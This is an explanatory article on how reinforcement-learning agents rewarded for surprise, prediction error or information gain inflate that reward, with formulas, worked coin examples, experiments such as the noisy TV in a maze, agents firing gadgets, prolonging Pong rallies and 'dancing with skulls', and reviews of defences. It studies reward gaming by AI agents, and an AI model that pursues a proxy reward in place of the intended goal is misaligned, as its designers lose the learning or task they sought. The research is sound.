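# How agents rewarded for information can inflate their own reward

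## What is an information-gain reward, and what counts as gaming it?

An information-gain reward measures how much an observation changes a learning agent's beliefs. The agent computes the reward from its own beliefs, and training pushes it to maximise that reward. Engineers use information gain, along with related rewards for surprise, prediction error and improvement in prediction, to make artificial agents explore. These rewards are proxies for learning about the surroundings, which is hard to measure directly, and each can rise while the agent learns little or nothing.

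The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the usual setup, in which the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and acts, and a component Barto calls the critic returns a reward signal. Over many steps, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to raise the total reward it expects in future. Later rewards often count for less, by a fixed factor per step called the discount.

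This works poorly when the reward is nearly always zero. If an agent must complete a long chain of actions before anything scores, its early attempts all look equally worthless, including the ones that came close. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own predictions or beliefs, to the task reward, which measures success at what they want done. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write the sum in its common form:

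total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The constant β sets how much exploration counts. Some researchers drop the task reward. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019), for example, compares 14 intrinsic rewards this way in a simple prediction problem. The learning algorithm handles both kinds of reward in the same way, so an intrinsic reward is easy to add, but training will also strengthen any behaviour that raises that reward, whether or not the agent learns anything.

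### Four quantities that designers reward

Most of these designs rely on a world model, the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe after an action.

*Surprisal* measures how unexpected an observation was. If the agent gave probability p(o) to the observation o before seeing it, then

surprisal = −log₂ p(o)

An event with probability one half scores 1 bit, an event with probability one quarter scores 2 bits, and a certainty scores nothing.

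*Prediction error* is the distance between what the world model predicted and what came:

prediction error = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

Prediction error suits world models that output a single best guess, such as a predicted camera image, instead of a list of probabilities. If we treat that guess as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal is a constant multiple of the squared prediction error, plus another constant.

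*Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about some stated unknown. Let θ range over the hypotheses the agent is considering, with p(θ) its belief in each before the observation and p(θ | o) its belief afterwards. Then

information gain = Σ p(θ | o) × log₂ [ p(θ | o) / p(θ) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Statisticians know this expression as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An agent that has yet to act can average it over the observations it thinks possible, which gives the expected information gain of an action; the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that average in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment provides. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat it as the ideal reward for exploration but point out its cost. The agent has to represent its hypotheses explicitly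 and update its belief in them by Bayes' rule, which is generally intractable in a rich environment.

*Learning progress* is the fall in the world model's error after an update. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give the one-step version:

learning progress = error before the update − error after the update

Both errors are computed on the same observation, so the agent needs to see it only once. When the world model outputs probabilities, the error can be surprisal, and learning progress is then measured in bits.

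Papers use these names inconsistently. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "learning progress" as a Kullback–Leibler divergence over the world model's parameters, which is information gain. Linke and colleagues list the same divergence as "Bayesian surprise", although it can be zero for an event with very high surprisal. A claim that a "curiosity" or "surprise" reward copes with noise therefore means little without the reward's formula.

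### Two coins

If an agent knows that a coin is fair, each outcome has probability one half, so every toss yields 1 bit of surprisal, however many times the coin is tossed. The information gain is zero every time, because the agent has no uncertainty about the coin that a toss could reduce.

Now take a coin that is either fair or two-headed, at even odds. The agent expects heads with probability 3/4. If heads comes up, its belief in the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Tails settles the matter: the coin is fair, and the gain is a full bit. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes give an expected gain of about 0.31 bits on the first toss. Over any number of tosses the expected total cannot exceed 1 bit, since one bit is all the uncertainty there was between two equally likely hypotheses. (A lucky run can score more. Heads followed by tails yields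 about 1.67 bits, and the average over all possible runs still stays within the limit.)

The table gives the expected reward from one toss under each formula. For prediction error, heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the world model's prediction is the probability it assigns to heads. The last row assumes an agent that updates exactly by Bayes' rule and measures its error as surprisal.

| Reward | Coin known to be fair | Coin either fair or two-headed, first toss |
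|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1.00 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.31 bits |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.36 bits |

Surprisal and prediction error are both higher for the fair coin, even though the agent can learn nothing from tossing it. If the agent is trained on either reward and can choose between the coins, it gets the most reward by tossing the fair one.

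The fair coin's unpredictability is irreducible randomness, which more data can't remove; many papers call it aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about which coin is on the table is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which more tosses remove. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, for an agent that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, expected surprisal equals the expected information gain plus the entropy (average surprisal) that would remain if the agent already knew the truth about its environment. In the example, the expected surprisal of 0.81 bits splits into 0.31 bits of information gain and 0.50 bits of randomness. The randomness is 0.50 bits because there is a one-half chance that the coin is the fair one, which yields 1 bit per toss. As the agent learns, the expected information gain shrinks to zero while the randomness remains.

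Bhaskara and Wang observe that a world model of limited size, trained for a limited time, has some error left that a better model could have removed. For that model, the remaining error behaves like noise, even if a simple rule generates the data.

The other complication is the zero for learning progress. Elmoznino and colleagues state that learning progress gives no reward for pure noise, but Bhaskara and Wang say only that it gives less, which is the safer claim for ordinary learners. Suppose a world model guesses 0.5 for the fair coin and moves its guess a tenth of the way toward each result. After heads, the guess is 0.55, and the error on that toss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. The agent gets a reward of 0.05, and about as much on every later toss, while its guess fluctuates around 0.5 and gets no better. Linke and colleagues call this kind of learner "non-introspective", because it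 keeps updating whether or not progress is possible.

### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model's expectations didn't match reality. The agent would seek out situations that it predicted badly, its world model would improve on them, the reward would disappear, and the agent would get "bored" and move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described the flaw in this proposal. In an environment with some randomness, the reward never disappears, so the agent concentrates on whatever is inherently unpredictable, such as a fair coin. Later writers named this the noisy TV problem.

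The second paper rewarded improvement in the world model's reliability instead of rewarding its error. An extra neural network learned to estimate how large the world model's error would be in each situation. After each observation, the agent was rewarded if that estimate fell and penalized if it rose, in addition to any outside reward. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Because he compared the system only with random exploration, the result is stronger evidence for directed exploration in general than for rewarding improvement instead of error.

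In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber argued that an agent should be rewarded for progress in finding regularities it had not known about. An agent that always stays in the dark should get no reward because its experience is perfectly predictable, and neither should one watching a screen of white noise, because no learner could compress the detail it sees.

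Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks as agents, returned to these ideas in the 2010s. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, a 2017 method by Deepak Pathak and others revived interest in plain prediction error. The method measured error on learned features meant to capture only what the agent can affect, instead of on raw pixels. Bhaskara and Wang class it as the original 1991 reward with a different measure of distance, and expect it to have the same weakness. Other researchers approximated information gain, for instance by training several world models and using their disagreement as a sign of reducible uncertainty.

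The same formulas are now used to train language models. One reason, *Count Counts* (2025) argues, is that scoring only the final answer drives models toward repetitive reasoning. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play Twenty Questions, rewarding each question by how much the reply raised the model's probability for the secret word. They measured the change as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. Averaged over the model's updated beliefs about what the word might be, that log-ratio is exactly the information gain. The model was rewarded when the probability rose but not penalized when it fell. A model with 4 billion parameters found the word in 33.7% of test games, against 24.4% for one trained on final outcomes. Some of the difference may come from scoring each turn separately,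 which the comparison training did not do. *CIGPO* (2026) applies a similar log-ratio to agents that read evidence in several steps, and takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of a model so that training cannot shift them.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian surprise to choose which hypotheses an automated research system should test on 21 real datasets. Human experts also found about two thirds of the system's discoveries surprising. This is decent evidence that its belief changes reflected more than its own ignorance, though a surprising result may still be unimportant.

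Some language-model bonuses are less closely tied to learning. *CDE* (2025) describes a curiosity bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, and caps it because an uncapped bonus could reward strange, poor answers. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object that such a bonus depends only on the model's output and never on how an environment responds. They would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that predict their environment and act to predict it better. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but it also affects how to interpret the bonus, because a model can produce varied output without having learned anything about the world.

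### When the reward and the learning come apart

An agent games its intrinsic reward when its behaviour raises the reward without producing the learning its designers wanted to encourage. The agent need not intend to cheat. Not every wasted step counts as gaming, however. An agent that watches a noisy screen for a while, finds nothing to learn and leaves has explored normally.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a proof to show how clearly the two can diverge. In the proof, a machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays lit and produces random digits and colours according to a rule the agent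 already knows. The alarm is audible in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues compare what the two choices teach by asking whether the record from one could be used to simulate the record from the other. An agent that inspected can simulate the display's output, since it knows the rule. An agent that watched the display cannot reconstruct the answer it skipped, because an alarm that has been silent so far might ring later or never. Inspection therefore teaches strictly more. However, when an agent is rewarded by surprisal with any discount factor below one, every optimal policy skips inspection and watches the display. Rewarding information gain favours inspection under the same discounting.

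The result concerns ideal policies, and no one trained an agent to obtain it. It shows that even an agent that optimised this reward perfectly would stare at noise, so too little training cannot be the only reason agents do this.

Researchers have observed, proved possible or imagined several ways an agent could game its reward: watching noise, causing chaos, scrambling things and looking again, making puzzles in order to solve them, forgetting and relearning, and, when the reward is for avoiding surprise, retreating to places where nothing happens.

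### Information as an end and as a means

An agent may also learn something real that nobody needs, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. If the designers rewarded it for information about leaves, it isn't gaming the reward, but they probably chose the wrong thing for it to learn about. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the information was for.

An agent gets an intrinsic reward for learning something, regardless of what it later does with the knowledge. An agent with only a task reward gathers information before acting when this should improve its later choices, and the value of the information is the resulting increase in expected task reward. It is a classical theorem that free information never lowers the expected reward of an ideal agent of this kind.

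The second coin, which is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, shows how far the amount of information can differ from its value. Suppose the agent wins 1 point for correctly guessing the next toss. Heads is the best guess if the coin is two-headed and as good as tails if it is fair, so learning which coin it is provides one bit of information but has no value. Now suppose instead that the agent may buy a ticket for 0.80 points that returns 1 point if the next toss is heads. Without knowing which coin it is, the agent should decline, because the ticket returns 0.75 points on average. If it could find out first, it would buy only when the coin was two-headed and make 0.20 points half of the time, so the same bit is now worth 0.10 points on average.

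Designers mostly want agents to gather information because it is useful for something else. Elmoznino and colleagues justify exploration on the grounds that a good world model helps with whatever task comes later. Designers still reward agents for the information itself, because the later task is often unknown during exploration, or its reward is too rare for the agent to work out how useful more information would be. In the guessing game, an agent rewarded for information gain would give up points to identify the coin, while an agent that valued information only for its use would not look.

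## Why do agents rewarded for surprise seek randomness, or cause it?

Agents rewarded for surprise end up concentrating on randomness, a flaw that Schmidhuber described in 1991. The flaw follows from the definition of surprisal, and researchers have since seen it in trained agents. Some of those agents had no source of noise to watch and produced unpredictable events themselves.

### What remains when the world model is perfect

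Suppose an action leads to observation o with true probability p(o), and the world model gives it probability q(o). Averaged over what really happens, the agent's surprisal is

expected surprisal = −Σ p(o) × log₂ q(o) = entropy of p + divergence between p and q

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how wrong the world model is and shrinks as the model learns. When the world model is perfect, q equals p, the divergence is zero, and the expected surprisal equals the entropy. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the reward doesn't converge to zero even with infinite experience.

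An agent rewarded for squared prediction error also keeps getting reward from randomness after it has learned all it can. Its best prediction is the average of the possible observations, and the expected squared error of that prediction is the variance. A television that switches at random between two very different pictures therefore gives the agent much more reward than a coin flipped in the corner of its view, although each has an entropy of 1 bit.

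With a perfect world model, maximising reward means collecting as much entropy as possible. If the agent can repeat the most random action for ever, and can reach it without giving up much reward on the way, the best policy is to go there and stay. With discounting, a distant source must also yield enough extra entropy to make up for the delay. Suppose one source yields 5 bits per step where the agent stands, and another yields 8 bits per step after a ten-step walk with no surprises. With a discount of 0.9, the delay reduces the second source's value to the equivalent of 2.8 bits per step, so the agent stays where it is. With a discount of 0.99, the agent walks to the second source, because it is still worth the equivalent of 7.2 bits per step.

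An agent may keep seeking randomness even when it also receives a task reward. Suppose a television switches to one of eight equally likely channels each time the agent presses a button, yielding 3 bits per change. If β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, is only 0.01, each change adds 0.03 points to the total reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, changing channels forever is worth 0.03 / (1 − 0.99) = 3 points, more than a goal that pays 1 point and ends the episode. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that an intrinsic reward that never fades can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

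An agent in training has neither a perfect world model nor an optimal policy. Unfamiliar rooms surprise it too, and at first they may earn it more reward than noise does. So we should expect its exploration to go well for a while and then get worse as the rooms become familiar.

### The television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score, but one version still scored higher than random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues knew the entropy argument but said they had not seen the effect in these games, so they built an environment to produce it.

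The researchers began with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got 1 point for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents trained with only this reward did not reach the goal in any trial. Agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel.

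The researchers tried two versions of the reward. In both, the world model predicted features of the next image instead of its pixels. These features are a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. In one version, the network had random weights and was never trained. In the other, the researchers trained it to work out which action the agent had taken, so that its features would describe the things the agent controls.

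The television drastically slowed learning in both versions. In long runs, however, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. This is probably because they also received a task reward, so agents that found the goal by chance had a reason to leave the television, although Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation. They generally averaged three runs per curve, which is too few to show how often agents escape. The experiment does show that trained agents can get stuck on a source of randomness that someone has deliberately placed in their environment.

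Within two months, OpenAI researchers had found the trap in an ordinary game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents on six Atari games in which points are rare, including Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must cross many rooms and collect keys. They used "sticky actions", a common precaution in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that agents can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms. At the edge of a room, whether the next step changes the whole screen can depend on whether the game repeats the old action, which no world model can predict.

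This agent scored 400 points on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no exploration reward. In Private Eye, where Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour, it scored 33, compared with 105 without the reward. In a third game, Venture, the same reward raised the score from 0 to 1,712. So a surprise reward can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the agent finds a spot where randomness greatly changes what it sees. The researchers had added the randomness for an unrelated reason, not to attract the agent.

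### Why the remote control matters

The trained features in the maze experiment came from an earlier method meant to ignore irrelevant noise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The position of each leaf is nearly impossible to predict, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep watching.

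To avoid this, they chose what the world model predicts. A neural network turns each image into features. A second network takes the features from before and after an action and infers which action the agent took. Training keeps whatever information helps with that inference. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so training doesn't push the first network to encode their positions. The world model predicts only the features, so the leaves cause no prediction error.

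Pathak and colleagues tested this on a navigation task in VizDoom, an environment based on the video game Doom. They replaced 40% of each image with white noise. The agent with trained features still got a perfect score, while an agent that predicted pixels struggled.

The remedy filters out noise that carries no information about the agent's action, such as the leaves. But if a television's picture changes only when the agent presses a button on the remote control, a changed picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed it. To detect the change, the network has to compare two separately encoded images, so the features of each image must include some information about which channel was on. The world model must then predict that information for the next image, even though the next channel is random.

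The features from the untrained network were also vulnerable, because the network couldn't separate noise from other input. Some of the television picture therefore passed into its features from the start.

This explains the result in the maze, but it doesn't prove that every such network must fail. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish noise that is independent of everything else, noise that depends on where the agent is, and noise that depends on what it does, and they caution that features of this kind may fail in the last case. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the effect of this last kind of noise. They used a standard control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Agents using features trained in Pathak's way explored 91% of the car's possible positions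 and speeds without this action, and 13% with it.

Some of that drop is lost time, because no agent can explore while its car is frozen. But agents trained with six other exploration rewards lost only 12% to 64% of their coverage under the same freeze, while this method, which was designed to ignore noise, lost 86% once the agent could trigger the noise.

### Agents that make their own surprise

Researchers deliberately supplied the source of noise in the maze and the valley. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) didn't mean to add any when they trained agents with Pathak's reward to find goals in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes. The standard controls include a button that fires a gadget. Firing doesn't help to find the goal, but the agents learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition.

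In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) report that the same agents kept tagging walls with a laser-like beam. They write that an agent could in principle predict what each shot will look like, but that in practice this seems to require more knowledge of the simulated physics than the agent has. The environment did not need to be random for the shots to surprise the agent.

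With no task reward, the firing agents explored much less of the maze than agents with no reward of any kind, which in effect act at random. The firing agents covered 72 cells on average, over 30 runs, compared with 191 for the agents with no reward. The surprise-rewarded agents' coverage rose and then fell as training continued, which fits the prediction that exploration gets worse once the rooms are familiar.

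When Savinov and colleagues removed the firing button, coverage rose to only 87 cells, compared with 217 for the unrewarded agents. On video, the agents now tended to get stuck near walls. The researchers suggest that a small movement changes the view most when a wall is close, so staying there keeps prediction error high. If so, the agents had turned to the next best source of surprise.

The surprise reward was very harmful on its own, but adding a task reward limited the damage. In the mazes with the most distant goals, agents with the surprise reward scored 11.2 on average and agents without it scored 8.6, which is not a clear difference because scores usually varied by more than that between runs.

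In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent to control both paddles in the game Pong, rewarding it for surprise. Neither side received a score. Rallies grew longer until the emulator, the program that runs the game, reached a limit. It then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the controls.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that the players set out to break the game, although flashing colours are just what a surprise reward favours. Rallies were already getting longer before any had reached the limit, and an agent can't learn to aim for an event it has never experienced. Long rallies also earn reward without any failure at the end, because a lost ball sends the game back to a familiar starting position. Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided such resets in other games too. When the colours did change, the policy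 broke down, so the experiment couldn't show whether the players would have tried to trigger the change again. A fair test would compare agents on this emulator with agents on one that never fails, and check whether the first group prolongs its rallies beyond what the ordinary reward explains.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a post about the same research, adds that an agent trained against the game's built-in opponent also tried to prolong play rather than win. In Bowling, by contrast, the agent rewarded for surprise played better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. The researchers suspect that the scoreboard's unpredictable flashing after a strike rewarded it. If so, the agent was seeking noise there too, and bowling well happened to produce it.

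The random network distillation paper describes another behaviour under the heading "dancing with skulls". The agent's reward here instead measures how unfamiliar the current image is, by checking how well one network has learned to copy another network's output for that image. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the game points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!

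They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's past experience, which keeps the reward high. If so, the agent was seeking unfamiliar images, and the danger was a side effect. The report is based on watching the agent play, and the paper gives no count of how often this happened. Still, the behavior suggests that an agent can get stuck on a repetitive activity even when its reward is for novelty and doesn't directly depend on predicting the future.

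### Why chaos pays as well as noise

Savinov and Lillicrap's remark about tagging walls raises the question of how something predictable in principle can keep paying. Part of the answer is that a simple rule can magnify tiny errors. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply

x → 4x(1 − x)

The rule contains no randomness. If one run starts from 0.3 and another from 0.300001, both values are close to 0.043 after ten steps. After twenty, the first is about 0.94 and the second about 0.03.

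To see why, write x as sin²(πt), where t is between 0 and 1. Because 4 sin²a × cos²a = sin²(2a), each application of the rule doubles t. We can drop the whole-number part of the result because it doesn't affect x. In binary, doubling t shifts every digit one place to the left, and the first digit after the point drops off. Digits too far along to have much effect on x now will therefore determine its value later.

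An error in t therefore doubles at every step until it fills the whole range. The error in x grows unevenly, but it also doubles per step on average (the geometric average over a long run). If the agent measured the starting point to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, the measurement becomes useless for predicting x after about 20 steps, and twice as many digits would add only 20 more.

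Suppose an agent knows the rule perfectly and reads x to 20 binary digits at every step. It can predict all but about one digit's worth of each new reading, so its surprisal averages 1 bit per step for as long as it watches, the same as for flips of a fair coin. If it looks away for 20 steps, it can predict almost none of the next reading, which then has a surprisal of nearly 20 bits.

Suppose a cruder instrument shows the agent only whether x is above or below one half. If the starting point is drawn at random from x's long-run distribution, the readings have exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses. Past readings don't help predict the next one, because it depends on digits that haven't yet affected any reading. So the agent can't learn to predict the readings any better than coin tosses, even though the rule is deterministic and the agent knows it.

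In the physical world, collisions and turbulence magnify small differences in a similar way, so an agent rewarded for surprise can find it without a television by shaking a box of dice or stirring a tank of marbles. Imagine a robot that could either knock over a shelf of crockery or keep stirring the marbles. The crockery would be surprising only until the pieces had settled, whereas the marbles would produce reward on every stir. A robot that looked far enough ahead would prefer the marbles. We should therefore expect such agents to favour disorder they can renew. Wall tagging can be renewed in this way while the ammunition lasts, although Savinov and colleagues did not establish that the shots were chaotic in the mathematical sense. The agent's world model may have been too weak to predict them.

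### Noise that comes from the learner

Orderly events can look like noise to an agent whose world model is too small. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm or information hidden from the agent can cause the same problem.

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule, and the televisions in these experiments probably worked this way. A world model large enough to represent the rule could in principle predict the next channel, given a long enough record of the output. But a large enough model might still never learn the rule in training, and the output would then be effectively noise to that model. Hidden information can also make outcomes unpredictable. A face-down pack of cards has a fixed order, but every card surprises an agent that can't see the faces, however good its learning algorithm.

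In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues list these causes of prediction error alongside the one designers want to reward, which is that the agent has seen too few similar examples. A reward based on prediction error doesn't distinguish between them. An agent that gets the same reward for a badly modelled gadget as for an unexplored corridor has no reason to choose the corridor, whose reward will run out first.

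What counts as noise therefore depends on the learner. An agent whose world model captured the gadget's physics would stop getting a reward for tagging walls, and a memory of earlier rooms could remove some of the surprise from hidden information. A better model helps much less with chaos, because each extra digit of precision lets it predict only one more step.

### What newer work has found

The agents in the 2018 maze saw small greyscale images, and their learning methods are now old. Later researchers have repeated the test with larger images, harder tasks and newer rewards, and they still find the trap. The standard test for it is now noise that the agent can trigger.

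In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a television to carry through a three-dimensional maze. Each time the agent chose to watch, it saw a new image of white noise, so the television had in effect infinitely many channels. They tested random network distillation, the reward from the "dancing with skulls" paper. OpenAI had described this reward as immune to the noisy TV, but an agent using it did worse than one with no intrinsic reward. The reward copes with random transitions between familiar images, but here every noise image was new. Rewarding disagreement among several world models also did worse than giving no intrinsic reward.

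Hou and colleagues tested agents that saw colour images of 160 by 120 pixels in a maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents trained with each of the existing rewards they compared explored less in the noisy versions, and the photographs that the agent could call up reduced exploration more than the wall it could only look at. Agents trained with Hou and colleagues' own reward, which is based on learning progress, still explored well despite the noise.

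They made the same change to several Atari games, this time with the game score as a task reward. The exploration reward that did best in ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score in the noisy version. A good result in a quiet environment is therefore weak evidence of how a reward will behave near noise. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

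The original failure can still occur in small environments. Bhaskara and Wang reported in 2026 that an agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely in a test world where half the cells were random.

Such results can make noise seem more attractive to the agent than it is, because noise can also make a task harder to see and learn. In 2018, Savinov and colleagues controlled for this by covering a quarter of the agent's view with a television and testing agents with and without a prediction-error reward. The table shows the average task score, which rises by 10 each time the agent reaches the goal.

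| What the television showed | Nearer goals, no curiosity reward | Nearer goals, prediction-error reward | Distant goals, no curiosity reward | Distant goals, prediction-error reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No television | 27.0 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| New static at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| New static when the agent pressed a button | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| One of 3 pictures, drawn at random when the agent pressed a button | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

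With nearer goals, static cut the score of agents that had no curiosity reward by more than half. Nothing in their reward drew them to the static, so it must have hurt them in some other way, perhaps by making the images harder to learn from. With distant goals, the same static left those agents' average score unchanged, while the score of the surprise-rewarded agents fell by almost half. The result with distant goals is better evidence that the surprise reward itself did harm. But the scores vary a good deal between runs, and the table doesn't show how long the agents spent on the television.

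Researchers continue to add the same distraction to harder tasks. *CIG* (2026) adds it to mazes in which the agent has to fetch keys and move obstacles. Whenever the agent uses the "drop" action, the floor in its view changes to random colours. In a simulated puzzle for a robot arm, pressing a button gives the arm a new random appearance. The agent can keep causing surprises without moving through the maze or making progress on the puzzle.

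Almost all of this newer evidence comes from noise that researchers added deliberately. The best evidence for unplanned traps is still the firing gadget and the sticky actions. Sticky actions also remain a practical problem. Jarrett and colleagues modified a strong prediction-error method so that it would stop rewarding unpredictable outcomes, and the change improved exploration in hard Atari games with sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions, the original method already worked well, and the change preserved its performance without improving it.

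## Which reward designs resist noise, and how well?

Several reward designs make agents less attracted to noise, though none has resisted it in every test. Each replaces the size of the surprise with something that should run out: images the agent has not yet stored, disagreement that more data settles, error above an expected noise level, or improvement in the world model. Researchers usually designed the winning method in their own comparisons, so the results are more reliable evidence of the losing methods' weaknesses than of the winning methods' strengths.

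### Remembering what the agent has seen

If a television has a fixed set of channels, an agent can learn to recognise them all, even though it can't predict which comes next. Savinov and colleagues built on this with episodic curiosity, which rewards an agent for observations that take many steps to reach from any observation in its memory.

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. One neural network condenses each image into a list of numbers. A second compares two such lists and outputs a value near 1 if the agent could probably get from one image to the other within k steps, and near 0 if not. The researchers train both networks on the agent's own experience, using images at most k steps apart as examples of "near" and images much further apart as examples of "far". At each step the networks compare the current image with the stored ones, and the agent receives

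reward = α × (β − similarity to memory)

The constant α sets the size of the reward, and β sets the similarity at which it turns negative. The similarity is the 90th percentile of the comparisons, because the highest value is too sensitive to a single mistaken comparison. The agent stores an image only if its reward passes a threshold. If it stored every image, each one would be one step away from the image just stored, and nothing would count as new.

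Savinov and Lillicrap expect the television to stop attracting an agent once the agent has seen every channel, which takes about 29 presses on average if there are ten equally likely channels. A well-trained comparison network should weaken the attraction sooner, because even an unseen channel is only one step from the previous picture. In the mazes where agents rewarded for surprise kept firing their gadget, agents with episodic curiosity covered at least four times as much ground.

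An endless supply of new images weakens this defence. If every press brings fresh static, the memory never contains the next image, so the agent keeps earning reward unless the comparison network treats all static as alike. The memory also has a fixed size. Once it is full, each new image replaces a randomly chosen old one, so a television with enough channels can displace its own earlier images from memory. Because the memory starts empty in each episode, the same channels can earn a reward again in the next one.

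Hou and colleagues tested a 2025 method of this family, which rewards the estimated distance to the nearest stored image. In their simple test with images of handwritten digits, the same image always followed a 0, while a random image of a digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. The memory-based reward stayed higher for the random pairs.

### Disagreement among several models

A designer can also train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions differ:

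reward = variance of the models' predictions

The models start from different random weights, so they disagree about anything unfamiliar. Given enough data from a television with random channels, they should all come to predict the average of the pictures. Their predictions would still be wrong each time the channel changed, but the models would no longer disagree, so the reward would vanish. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that an exact information-gain reward shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment behaves, and discusses groups of models as one way to approximate that reward. The approximation works only if the models come to agree.

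Models may keep disagreeing about random outcomes even after many observations. Suppose several models each estimate a fair coin's chance of heads from their own 100 tosses. The variance between their estimates is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the squared prediction error of 0.25. But if each model instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, the variance stays near 0.013 however many tosses they see. In an image, thousands of random pixels can each contribute lasting variance like this.

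*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) found that real models did not converge. The agent stood in the middle of a simulated room and could only turn to watch the spheres in one of four quadrants. In the harder version, the spheres in three quadrants moved at random, while those in the fourth followed a pattern, such as one chasing another. For seven of the eight patterns tested, an agent rewarded for disagreement among its three world models gave clearly more attention to the random spheres than an agent that turned at random. More models would not fit in the computer's memory, and a larger group might have done better.

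The kind of noise matters too. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) gave agents an action that filled about half their view of a small grid world with random values. Agents rewarded for disagreement still explored the grid world well. Rewarding disagreement failed in versions of Mario and Space Invaders where the extra action showed random photographs, and in Mario it did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs.

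### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had a different repair to test. They keep prediction error as the reward but subtract the amount of error that the agent expects noise to cause. Their world model has two outputs, a best guess of the next image and a variance for each pixel, which estimates how far off the guess will be. The agent receives

reward = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

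If a television's pictures cause an average squared error of 50 and the network has learned to predict a variance of 50, the reward averages zero when η is 1.

The network learns both outputs by minimising, for each pixel,

squared error / predicted variance + λ × log(predicted variance)

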